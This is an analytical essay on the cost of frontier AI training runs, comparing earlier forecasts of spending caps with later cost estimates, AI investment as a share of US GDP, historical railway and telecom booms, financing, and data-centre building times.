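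The estimated growth rate of 2.4-fold a year has a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices to calculate costs gives 2.5-fold growth, although the individual costs are about twice as high. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose production cost the researchers had to estimate, raises the growth rate to about threefold. Individual models can lie well above or below the trend line, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale).

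GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced model in the data. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from its release in March 2023 and projected a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said developers would spend close to that amount on a single run in 2024.

A research budget also covers staff. For GPT-4 and three other models, staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the full development cost, and computing hardware made up 47–64%. If that hardware range applies to the $90 million of hardware that GPT-4 and its experiments used up, the whole project cost roughly $140–190 million, still less than 1% of Carey's cap for a company.

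### The costliest runs since GPT-4

Costs after 2023 are harder to measure because the leading developers publish little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 4- to 5-fold a year, but notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. It also reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these figures imply that costs grow 3.1- to 3.8-fold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives a wider range for the leading edge, 2- to 3.5-fold.

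If the cost of the most expensive training run grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's, it would reach about $1.1 billion by the end of 2026, or about $4.7 billion if it grew 3.5-fold a year.

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest lower figures, at least for its own models. In December 2026 its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models and that many had used far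 less than 10^26.

The cost of such a run can be estimated roughly from OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity rose that year from the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million. If capacity averaged one million H100s, OpenAI paid around $1.80 per chip-hour. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. The run would cost about $130 million, or $165 million after the 30% rise in rental prices that Epoch AI reports for early 2026.

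Even at a much higher price for compute, the run would cost far less than the caps. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second site. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost less than $400 million.

Anthropic said "most", so some runs may have been larger. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) reports Anthropic's clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. In his worked example, Fable 5 took 3×10^26, which would cost $400–500 million at the prices above. He had previously guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models took 3×10^26, and after the disclosure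 he halved his estimate of the hardware time they needed. His guess for Anthropic's next large model is 1.5×10^27, or about $2 billion, but Anthropic has postponed that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

Kaplan attributes the modest runs to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal without more pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A developer with more money therefore has good uses for it besides a bigger final run.

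Lack of money doesn't explain the size of Anthropic's training runs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes the company's filing for a share sale, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Those commitments are four times Carey's cap for the US government, though they cover many runs as well as serving paying customers.

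### Did any run reach $20 billion?

Almost certainly, no training run had reached these caps by 2026. OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025 was below $20 billion. Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so no Anthropic training run in those six months can have cost more than that.

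These totals don't rule out a $20 billion run at OpenAI in 2026, because the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. But at the prices above, a run of that size would need four to five million H100-equivalents for three months. OpenAI began the year with 1.7 million for all its research, training and users. Google owned about five million, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Either company would have had to give up most of its other work for a run more than a hundred times the size of the training run for a typical Claude model.

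The answer changes if Carey's $20 billion is the price of the cluster. xAI planned to expand Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At roughly $20,000–30,000 each, including networking and buildings, the finished site would cost $28–42 billion. A training run there would therefore exceed Carey's figure, although three months of training would use up only a small part of the site's value.

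The timing fits the older data well. Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition costs grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs would rise from GPT-4's $800 million to $20 billion in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If a dollar buys 30% more capacity each year, the cost of the record site also grows about 2.5-fold a year.

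### What all companies invest in a year

The leading developers of frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15%, counting research, training and running models for users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Compute not used by these developers went to other language models, to systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and to AI for images, biology and robotics.

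A typical training run is tiny on this scale. If all the AI chips then operating could have worked on a single model, they would have completed 10^26 operations in under four and a half hours.

Capital expenditure has nevertheless grown rapidly. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter study spent $155 billion in 2022. Four of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is more than 4.6 times the 2022 total, even though it excludes Oracle, the fifth company. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, more than the $200 billion that Carey thought the US government might spend on one experiment.

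These totals cover capital expenditure of every kind. The large cloud companies' figures include data centre buildings, land, servers and networking equipment (Federal Reserve, 2026), and Amazon's also include warehouses. Other series are narrower or broader, so the share of GDP that goes to AI depends on which spending is counted.

| Series | What it includes | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, US data centre investment | Data centre construction, networking equipment, and spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend | 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026 |
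| Fitzgerald, four companies | All their capital expenditure, inside and outside the US | About 2.3% in 2026, if they meet their guidance |
| Epoch AI, all AI capital expenditure | AI chips and data centres worldwide | About 3%, at a yearly rate near $1 trillion during 2026 |
| Apricitas, an economics newsletter | US data centres, computers and all software development | About 3.5%, when the total first exceeded $1 trillion a year |

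The narrowest series is the best match for a share of GDP because it leaves out foreign spending and most ordinary business computing. By that measure, investment in early 2026 was 1.4% of GDP, three and a half times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The broadest series is a poor measure of AI investment because about three quarters of it is software development, and much of that software would exist without AI.

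AI investment on the narrow definition probably passed 1% of GDP around the middle of 2025. That date comes from working back from 1.4%, assuming AI investment grew 70% a year, which is Epoch AI's growth rate for the large cloud companies' capital expenditure. The four companies' total spending reached 1% slightly earlier. It was about $250 billion in 2024, or 0.9% of GDP, and had risen to a yearly rate of about 1.5% by the third quarter of 2025.

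The date when AI spending passed 0.4% of GDP is less certain. The same backward calculation gives mid-2023, but it assumes steady growth, which may not have happened. Panday and Gruenwald, in *data center investment moves macro needle*, estimate that investment in data centres and related technology made US GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the 2011–2022 trend. On that stricter definition, which counts only the investment above trend, AI may not have passed 0.4% until early 2025. The five companies' total capital expenditure cannot be used to date the crossing, because it was already 0.6% of GDP in 2022, when much of it had nothing to do with AI.

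This spending does not exceed the caps of 1% of GDP that Carey and Cotra set, which applied to a single experiment or run. But it shows that private investors are willing to put a larger share of the economy into AI than the government put into either megaproject. In 2020, Levin and Maas judged that the private sector could not undertake a project on that scale.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares the forecasts with what happened, using the cost of a single run wherever the forecast did.

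| Forecast | What it implied | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, company cap | A $20 billion experiment between spring 2022 and early 2023, after which companies could not keep up with the trend | GPT-4 cost about $40 million in March 2023, and almost certainly no run has reached $20 billion |
| Carey, government cap | A $200 billion experiment between spring 2023 and mid-2024 | No run came close |
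| Lohn and Musser, National Ignition Facility | A $3.5 billion model in October 2022 | GPT-4, released five months later, cost about a ninetieth as much |
| Lohn and Musser, Higgs search | A $13.25 billion model in May 2023 | No model came close |
| Lohn and Musser, Apollo and US GDP | Trend reaches $450 billion in October 2024 and all of US GDP in June 2026 | No model came close |
| Lohn and Musser, end of the trend | The 3.4-month doubling breaks by early 2025 | Correct, and it had broken before they wrote |
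| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million for the largest experiment by the end of 2024 | Too low, since GPT-4 had passed it in 2023 |
| Cotra | A $1 billion run in 2025 | Probably somewhat high, but much closer than the others |

Lohn and Musser were right that OpenAI's trend would break. The trend implied a model trained with about 10^26 operations by the end of 2021. Five years later, most new Claude models were still below that. By early 2025, the trend implied about 2×10^29 operations, but the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 3, was about 500 times smaller.

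Carey expected growth in compute to slow when spending reached the limit, but it slowed while the most expensive training runs still cost thousands of times less than his company cap, so the slowdown does not support the caps. Compute then kept growing at the slower pace for years after the last date he gave.

The superforecasters, by contrast, guessed too low. If costs grew 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4, the most expensive run at the end of 2024 would have cost $190–380 million, five to eleven times their median. GPT-4 alone would have exceeded the $70 million high end of their range if priced at cloud rates, which put its cost at about twice the amortised figure.

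Cotra's figure is harder to judge. Grok 3 would have cost about $500 million at the price OpenAI paid in 2025, or roughly half that on an amortised basis, but another developer may have spent more later in the year without disclosing it. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives $0.5–1.3 billion by the end of 2025. Her estimate, made five years ahead, was therefore probably within a factor of four.

### Carey's formula with measured growth

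Carey's method gives very different dates with better inputs. The next table starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and keeps his caps and the costs of the two cheaper science projects at their original dollar values. It uses two growth rates. Cottier and colleagues measured the slower one, and the faster one is close to what compute growth since 2020 implies.

| Cap | Costs grow 3.5-fold a year | Costs grow 2.4-fold a year |
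|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion (National Ignition Facility) | Late 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| $13.25 billion (Higgs search) | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2029 |
| $20 billion (Carey, company) | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| $200 billion (Carey, US government) | Around the start of 2030 | Late 2032 |

If the starting cost includes experiments, as Carey's did, it rises to $90 million and every date in the table becomes 8 to 11 months earlier. Kaplan's statement suggests later dates. If the largest runs of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, costs have grown more slowly since GPT-4 than even the 2.4-fold rate.

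The new dates for the $20 billion cap are five to eight years later than Carey's. Both calculations use the same cap, so the whole difference comes from the path of costs. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from his own starting point, spending would have reached $20 billion in early 2027, four to five years later than he expected. The other three years come from his starting point, AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually expensive for its time. Projecting back from GPT-4 at 2.4-fold a year gives about $350,000 for the most expensive run of October 2017, but Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost about $3 million, a level the trend took years to reach.

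His assumption about chip prices was reasonable. Comparing AlphaGo Zero's final run with OpenAI's bill for 2025 suggests that the amount of compute a dollar buys grew tenfold about every six or seven years, well within his range of 4 to 12 years. But the assumption that compute would keep growing tenfold a year until the money ran out was wrong.

Raising the cap could not realistically have corrected the predicted dates. At Carey's slower growth rate, delaying the end of the trend by even five years would have required a cap of more than $80 trillion, over twice the yearly output of the United States. The error in the cap is still unknown because no training run has cost close to the capped amount. With costs growing more slowly, any such error would also shift the end date by more than it would have in 2018.

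## Whether a share of GDP still limits AI spending

By early 2026, AI investment had passed the peak GDP shares of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The two megaprojects may have been the wrong reference class, in which case a better one could still give a usable limit, or past shares of GDP may be little help in predicting how far private investment can go. Economists writing about the AI boom have mostly looked for a better reference class. They compare AI with railways, electricity and telecommunications, which private companies built because they expected customers to pay.

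This deals with Stine's objection that the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing. But the new shares are even less consistent than the old ones.

### How large the earlier booms were

Published peaks for American railways range from 2.6% of GDP to nearly 6%. The low figure comes from *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, 2017), which covers 1828 to 1860 and uses net investment, or spending minus the wear on existing track and equipment. Net investment averaged 1.7% of GDP in the 1850s and peaked at 2.6% in 1854. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* gives 2.6% as the maximum for railways, but the data stop before the Civil War, and the biggest building boom came after the war.

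Ahamed (2026) reports in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that during that later boom the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. Justin Fox (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) finds a peak close to 6% at about the same time, using a series from a 1960 book by the economist Melville Ulmer. Both put the average for the 1870s and 1880s at about 2.5%. Their peaks are higher than the 1854 figure because they cover a bigger boom and don't subtract wear and tear.

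Subtracting wear would matter even more for AI than for railways, because chips don't last as long as track. On Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, 57% of what the five largest investors spend from 2024 to 2027 replaces worn-out equipment. If that held for the whole industry, gross AI investment of 1.8% of GDP would be about 0.8% net, less than a third of the railway figure for 1854.

The size of the late-1990s boom as a share of GDP depends on which spending is counted. Telecommunications investment alone peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 (Slok 2026, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*). Investment in all information technology equipment and software reached 4.6% in the last quarter of that year, by Fox's count. But Ahamed estimates that such spending was already 3% of GDP before the boom, so the boom added less than two percentage points.

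The evidence is weakest for electricity. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs wrote that electricity and personal computers had each set off investment booms of "as much as 2%" of GDP, but it gave no separate figure for either.

| Boom | Peak share of US GDP | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1854 | 2.6% | Net investment (Pereira and colleagues) |
| Railways, early 1870s | Nearly 5% to nearly 6% | Gross spending (Ahamed; Advisor Perspectives) |
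| Electricity | Up to 2% | Not defined (Goldman Sachs) |
| Telecommunications, 2000 | 1.2% | Telecom and fibre investment (Slok) |
| All information technology, 2000 | 4.6% | Equipment and software (Advisor Perspectives) |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% | Housing investment (Slok) |

### Where "2% to 5%" comes from

Many discussions of AI spending cite a single range for all these booms, 2% to 5% of GDP. The range comes from an October 2025 Goldman Sachs research note by Joseph Briggs and colleagues, *The AI Spending Boom Is Not Too Big*. In the note, as quoted in *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025), AI investment was below 1% of US GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in "prior large technology cycles". eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says* lists those cycles as the railway boom, electrification in the 1920s and the dot-com era.

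Briggs used the range again in August 2026, when AI investment had almost reached it. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment at 1.8% of US GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. Briggs says these levels are consistent with the "peak investment impulses" of earlier technologies, and that even large upward revisions would leave AI investment comfortably within the range.

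He doesn't define an impulse, and the comparison depends on the definition. For AI, the Goldman economists mostly count spending above its 2022 level. Measured the same way, as an increase over earlier spending, the dot-com boom was worth about 2% of GDP, and AI would overtake it in 2027. The electricity boom was no larger, so the case for room above 3% depends on the railway boom of the early 1870s, which ended in a financial crisis. Including the dot-com boom in the 5% makes that figure more reassuring, but it means comparing all IT spending in 2000 with only the added spending on AI.

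Slok compares increases in spending as a share of GDP, and the forecast increase for the large cloud companies is larger than the earlier ones in housing and telecommunications. He uses analysts' forecasts of the cloud companies' total capital expenditure, including what they spend abroad. This expenditure rises from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. Housing investment rose by 2.2 points over about a decade before 2005, and telecommunications investment by 0.4 points.

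The forecasts have a poor record. In 2023 Goldman's economists expected US AI investment to approach $100 billion by 2025, but the actual figure was about three times that. investingLive's *Why Goldman Sachs says AI spending is sustainable* (2025) reports that by October 2025 they expected 2–2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2028. They have since raised that forecast. Slok's figures imply a plateau at roughly 3% from 2027 to 2029, but analysts may again be underestimating what companies will spend.

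### What a past peak can show

Companies might have spent more than they did at a historical peak, so the peak may not be a ceiling. The caps based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo had the same weakness, and raising the cap from 0.4% to 5% of GDP doesn't remove it. But railways are better evidence in one respect, because their funding did run out.

In the early 1870s the banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railway from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. Ahamed writes that Cooke had raised only $14 million by the beginning of 1873. The Franco-Prussian War had unsettled the European markets where American railways borrowed, and companies had built competing lines through thinly populated country. Barely 100 of the 350 railway companies were paying dividends. Cooke lent the railway his depositors' money until his creditors cut him off in September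 1873. Within two years, a third of the country's railway bonds were no longer paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost stopped.

So a shortage of money can stop an infrastructure boom, and much faster than it stopped the Manhattan Project or Apollo. But railway building stopped because many lines earned too little and lenders had become nervous, not because it had reached 5% of GDP. Two decades later, after the crisis of 1893, railway investment fell to 0.3% of GDP. If funding for one technology in one country can run out at such different shares of GDP, the share isn't what limits spending.

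*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) compares the increase in AI-related investment, about 1% of US GDP by mid-2025, with earlier booms. Investment in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and in Australian mining in the 2000s each rose by more than five times as much relative to GDP.

Even if 5% of GDP were a real limit, it would be unclear when AI investment would reach it. Starting from Goldman's figure of 1.8% in 2026, investment would reach 5% in 2028 if it kept growing 70% a year, the recent pace of the large cloud companies. If its share of GDP kept growing only as fast as Goldman expects between 2027 and 2028, it would reach 5% in about 2033.

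A ceiling of 5% of GDP would also be a poor guide to the cost of training. That share is about $1.6 trillion a year. If one company spent a fifth of that on a cluster and trained a model on it for three months, the run would use up around $26 billion of the hardware's value, only slightly more than Carey's $20 billion company cap.

The size of the economy matters directly in one way, because data centres compete with other industries for workers, materials and capital. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that Goldman economists find AI investment displaces other technology spending and construction and raises companies' borrowing costs, though they think the effect is smaller than many people would expect. This competition should gradually make AI more expensive to build as its share of GDP grows, but there is no particular percentage at which it would stop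 the spending.

### Nesov's extrapolation

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) makes the most specific case that money will still end the growth in training compute. It bases this on the price of the largest training systems, including buildings and networking, rather than on past megaprojects. A system with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the kind used for frontier models in 2024, cost $4–5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000–500,000 newer chips, would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. This implies that costs grow 2.35-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Cottier and colleagues found for acquisition costs.

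At this pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody will pay the 2030 price unless AI has by then passed enough capability thresholds to become a transformative commercial success.

Growth in compute would then slow sharply. The computing power of the largest system has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, but most of that comes from spending more. With spending flat, only price-performance is left, at about 1.4-fold a year. Between 2022 and 2028 the largest systems would become roughly 2,000 times more powerful, and repeating that increase would take

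ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050. If spending instead stayed at a fixed share of GDP and grew 3% a year, the wait would be less than two years shorter. Once spending has stopped outrunning the economy, it matters little whether the limit is a sum of money or a percentage.

Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One pointed out that chip makers' profit margins would probably shrink if demand weakened, making systems 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would happen only once and would shorten the 22.5 years by 2.8. Another reader calculated from chip supply that if factories' output grew 1.3-fold a year and chips improved 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years, nearly three times as long as the first.

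The weak point in Nesov's argument is the date when spending stops growing, because he doesn't calculate a maximum. His judgement that $770 billion is too much depends on what AI will be earning by then, so his reasoning is closer to the investment view than to Carey's. The sum is about 2% of projected US GDP in 2030, a smaller share than went to railways in the 1870s, but it would all go into one system.

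### Income and borrowing

OpenAI is the clearest case for judging how close AI's income is to supporting systems of that size, because it earns most of its money from selling AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI was therefore spending about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue, with investors covering the difference.

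In the earlier example of a cluster that lasts five years, each $10 billion of hardware had to earn $2.64 billion a year after running costs. On those terms, Nesov's 2028 system would have to earn $37 billion a year, and the 2030 system about $200 billion. OpenAI currently has revenue at a rate of $40 billion a year and has nothing left after its costs.

OpenAI's revenue has recently grown almost threefold a year, faster than the cost of the largest systems, which has grown 2.35-fold a year. If that continued, the systems would become easier to afford as they got bigger. It can't continue for very long, since four more years would bring OpenAI's revenue to around $3 trillion a year. But $200 billion is only about half a percent of US GDP in 2030, and customers abroad would pay part of it. A single $770 billion system is possible if AI becomes useful enough, though it would be much harder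 to justify if several companies each built one for the same customers.

The loss is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a good part of it presumably comes from spending on research and on training future models. It doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on the models it already sells, but it does show that the company depends on investors' willingness to keep funding its losses.

Larger companies have begun to depend on outside money too. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, expects the five largest cloud companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 together. According to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), these commitments are growing faster than the companies' earnings and free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure), and some companies are issuing debt to cover the gap. Alphabet still had plenty of cash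 after its 2025 investments, but Oracle had put 46.5% of its revenue into capital expenditure over four quarters. Fox notes that this is a larger share than the telecommunications company WorldCom ever spent in the 1990s.

Aldasoro and colleagues find that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, had more than $200 billion outstanding to AI-related firms by the start of 2026. They estimate that this will reach $300–600 billion by 2030, so even the high estimate is less than the price of Nesov's 2030 system. These funds charge AI firms almost the same interest as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate compared with 6.1. Yet shareholders have priced AI firms as if they will earn exceptional profits. Either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits, and in both cases AI firms would find it harder to raise money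 once the mistake was recognized.

Some of the income also comes from inside the industry. Chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing from them. A fall in one company's income can therefore reduce both another's sales and the value of its investments. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions in this way. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for the economy, or about three times as much if demand responds little to price. In the model, only a large productivity gain keeps the boom going.

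Goldman's economists expect such a gain. Their October 2025 note estimated that AI productivity gains in the United States would bring companies extra income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5–19 trillion. Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) reports that the bank expects $7.6 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide from 2026 to 2031. The comparison is rough because the investment is global and spread over six years, but the spending would be hard to justify at the bottom of the income range and easy to justify at the top. Such a comparison is more informative about a limit than the 2–5% range, although it depends entirely on a productivity forecast.

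### Building times

Epoch AI argues that growth will slow even if investors remain willing to fund it. Larger computing projects take longer to go from planning to a released model, because power stations and chip factories take a long time to build even when there is enough money.

| What the developer needs | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
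| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to lead times, and Epoch AI's best guess is that this would delay the cluster to about 2035.

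A company can start the next data centre before it finishes the last, so a long wait doesn't slow growth by itself. The argument also depends on investors wanting to see results before they commit more. Epoch AI expects that they will, because returns are uncertain and a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it failed. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. The economic model GATE implies that investing $25 trillion in AI at once would be optimal, but Epoch AI itself finds this dubious. Investors are more likely to expand about tenfold at a time and check the income at each stage, and each check takes longer as the projects grow.

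Epoch AI is unsure how large the effect is. Projects the size of xAI's first Colossus data centre normally take one or two years, but xAI built it in 122 days. Better tests of what AI can earn might also let investors decide sooner. And because the delay applies to a company's total computing, training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

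So far the slowdown hasn't appeared at the largest sites, where the record for capacity still doubles every seven months. Companies have been ordering well ahead of results, as Anthropic did when it committed to about $800 billion of computing. That avoids the delay but makes money a bigger problem, because lenders and shareholders must finance several stages of growth before they know whether the first one pays.

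### Telling the limits apart

These explanations all predict slower growth at some point, so a slowdown alone won't show which is right. The price of renting chips would help tell them apart. If money runs short, companies cancel orders and the price falls. If building is too slow, companies with money compete for the available chips and the price stays high.

| What happens to AI investment | What it would suggest |
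|---|---|
| It levels off at 2–5% of GDP while AI income grows quickly, borrowing stays cheap and chips are easy to get | A share of GDP is a limit in its own right |
| It falls while chips and power are available, as lenders raise their rates and chip rents drop | Money is the limit |
| It passes the railway peak, and companies pay for most of it from AI income | Income raises the limit |
| It grows more slowly although companies have the funds, while waiting times lengthen and chip rents stay high | Building times are the limit |

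In 2026 the evidence suggested that supply was limiting AI spending. Goldman's economists found chip rents and their other leading indicators near the top of their range since 2022, and the BIS reported shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. But investors fund part of the demand for rented chips, so rents could stay high until shortly before that funding stopped.

Nesov's 2030 system should give an earlier answer. If it required a new chip factory, Epoch AI's lead times imply someone would have to start building it by 2026. If existing factories were enough, the developer would still need to order the data centres and power by about 2028, when Nesov expects a $140 billion system to test investors' patience.
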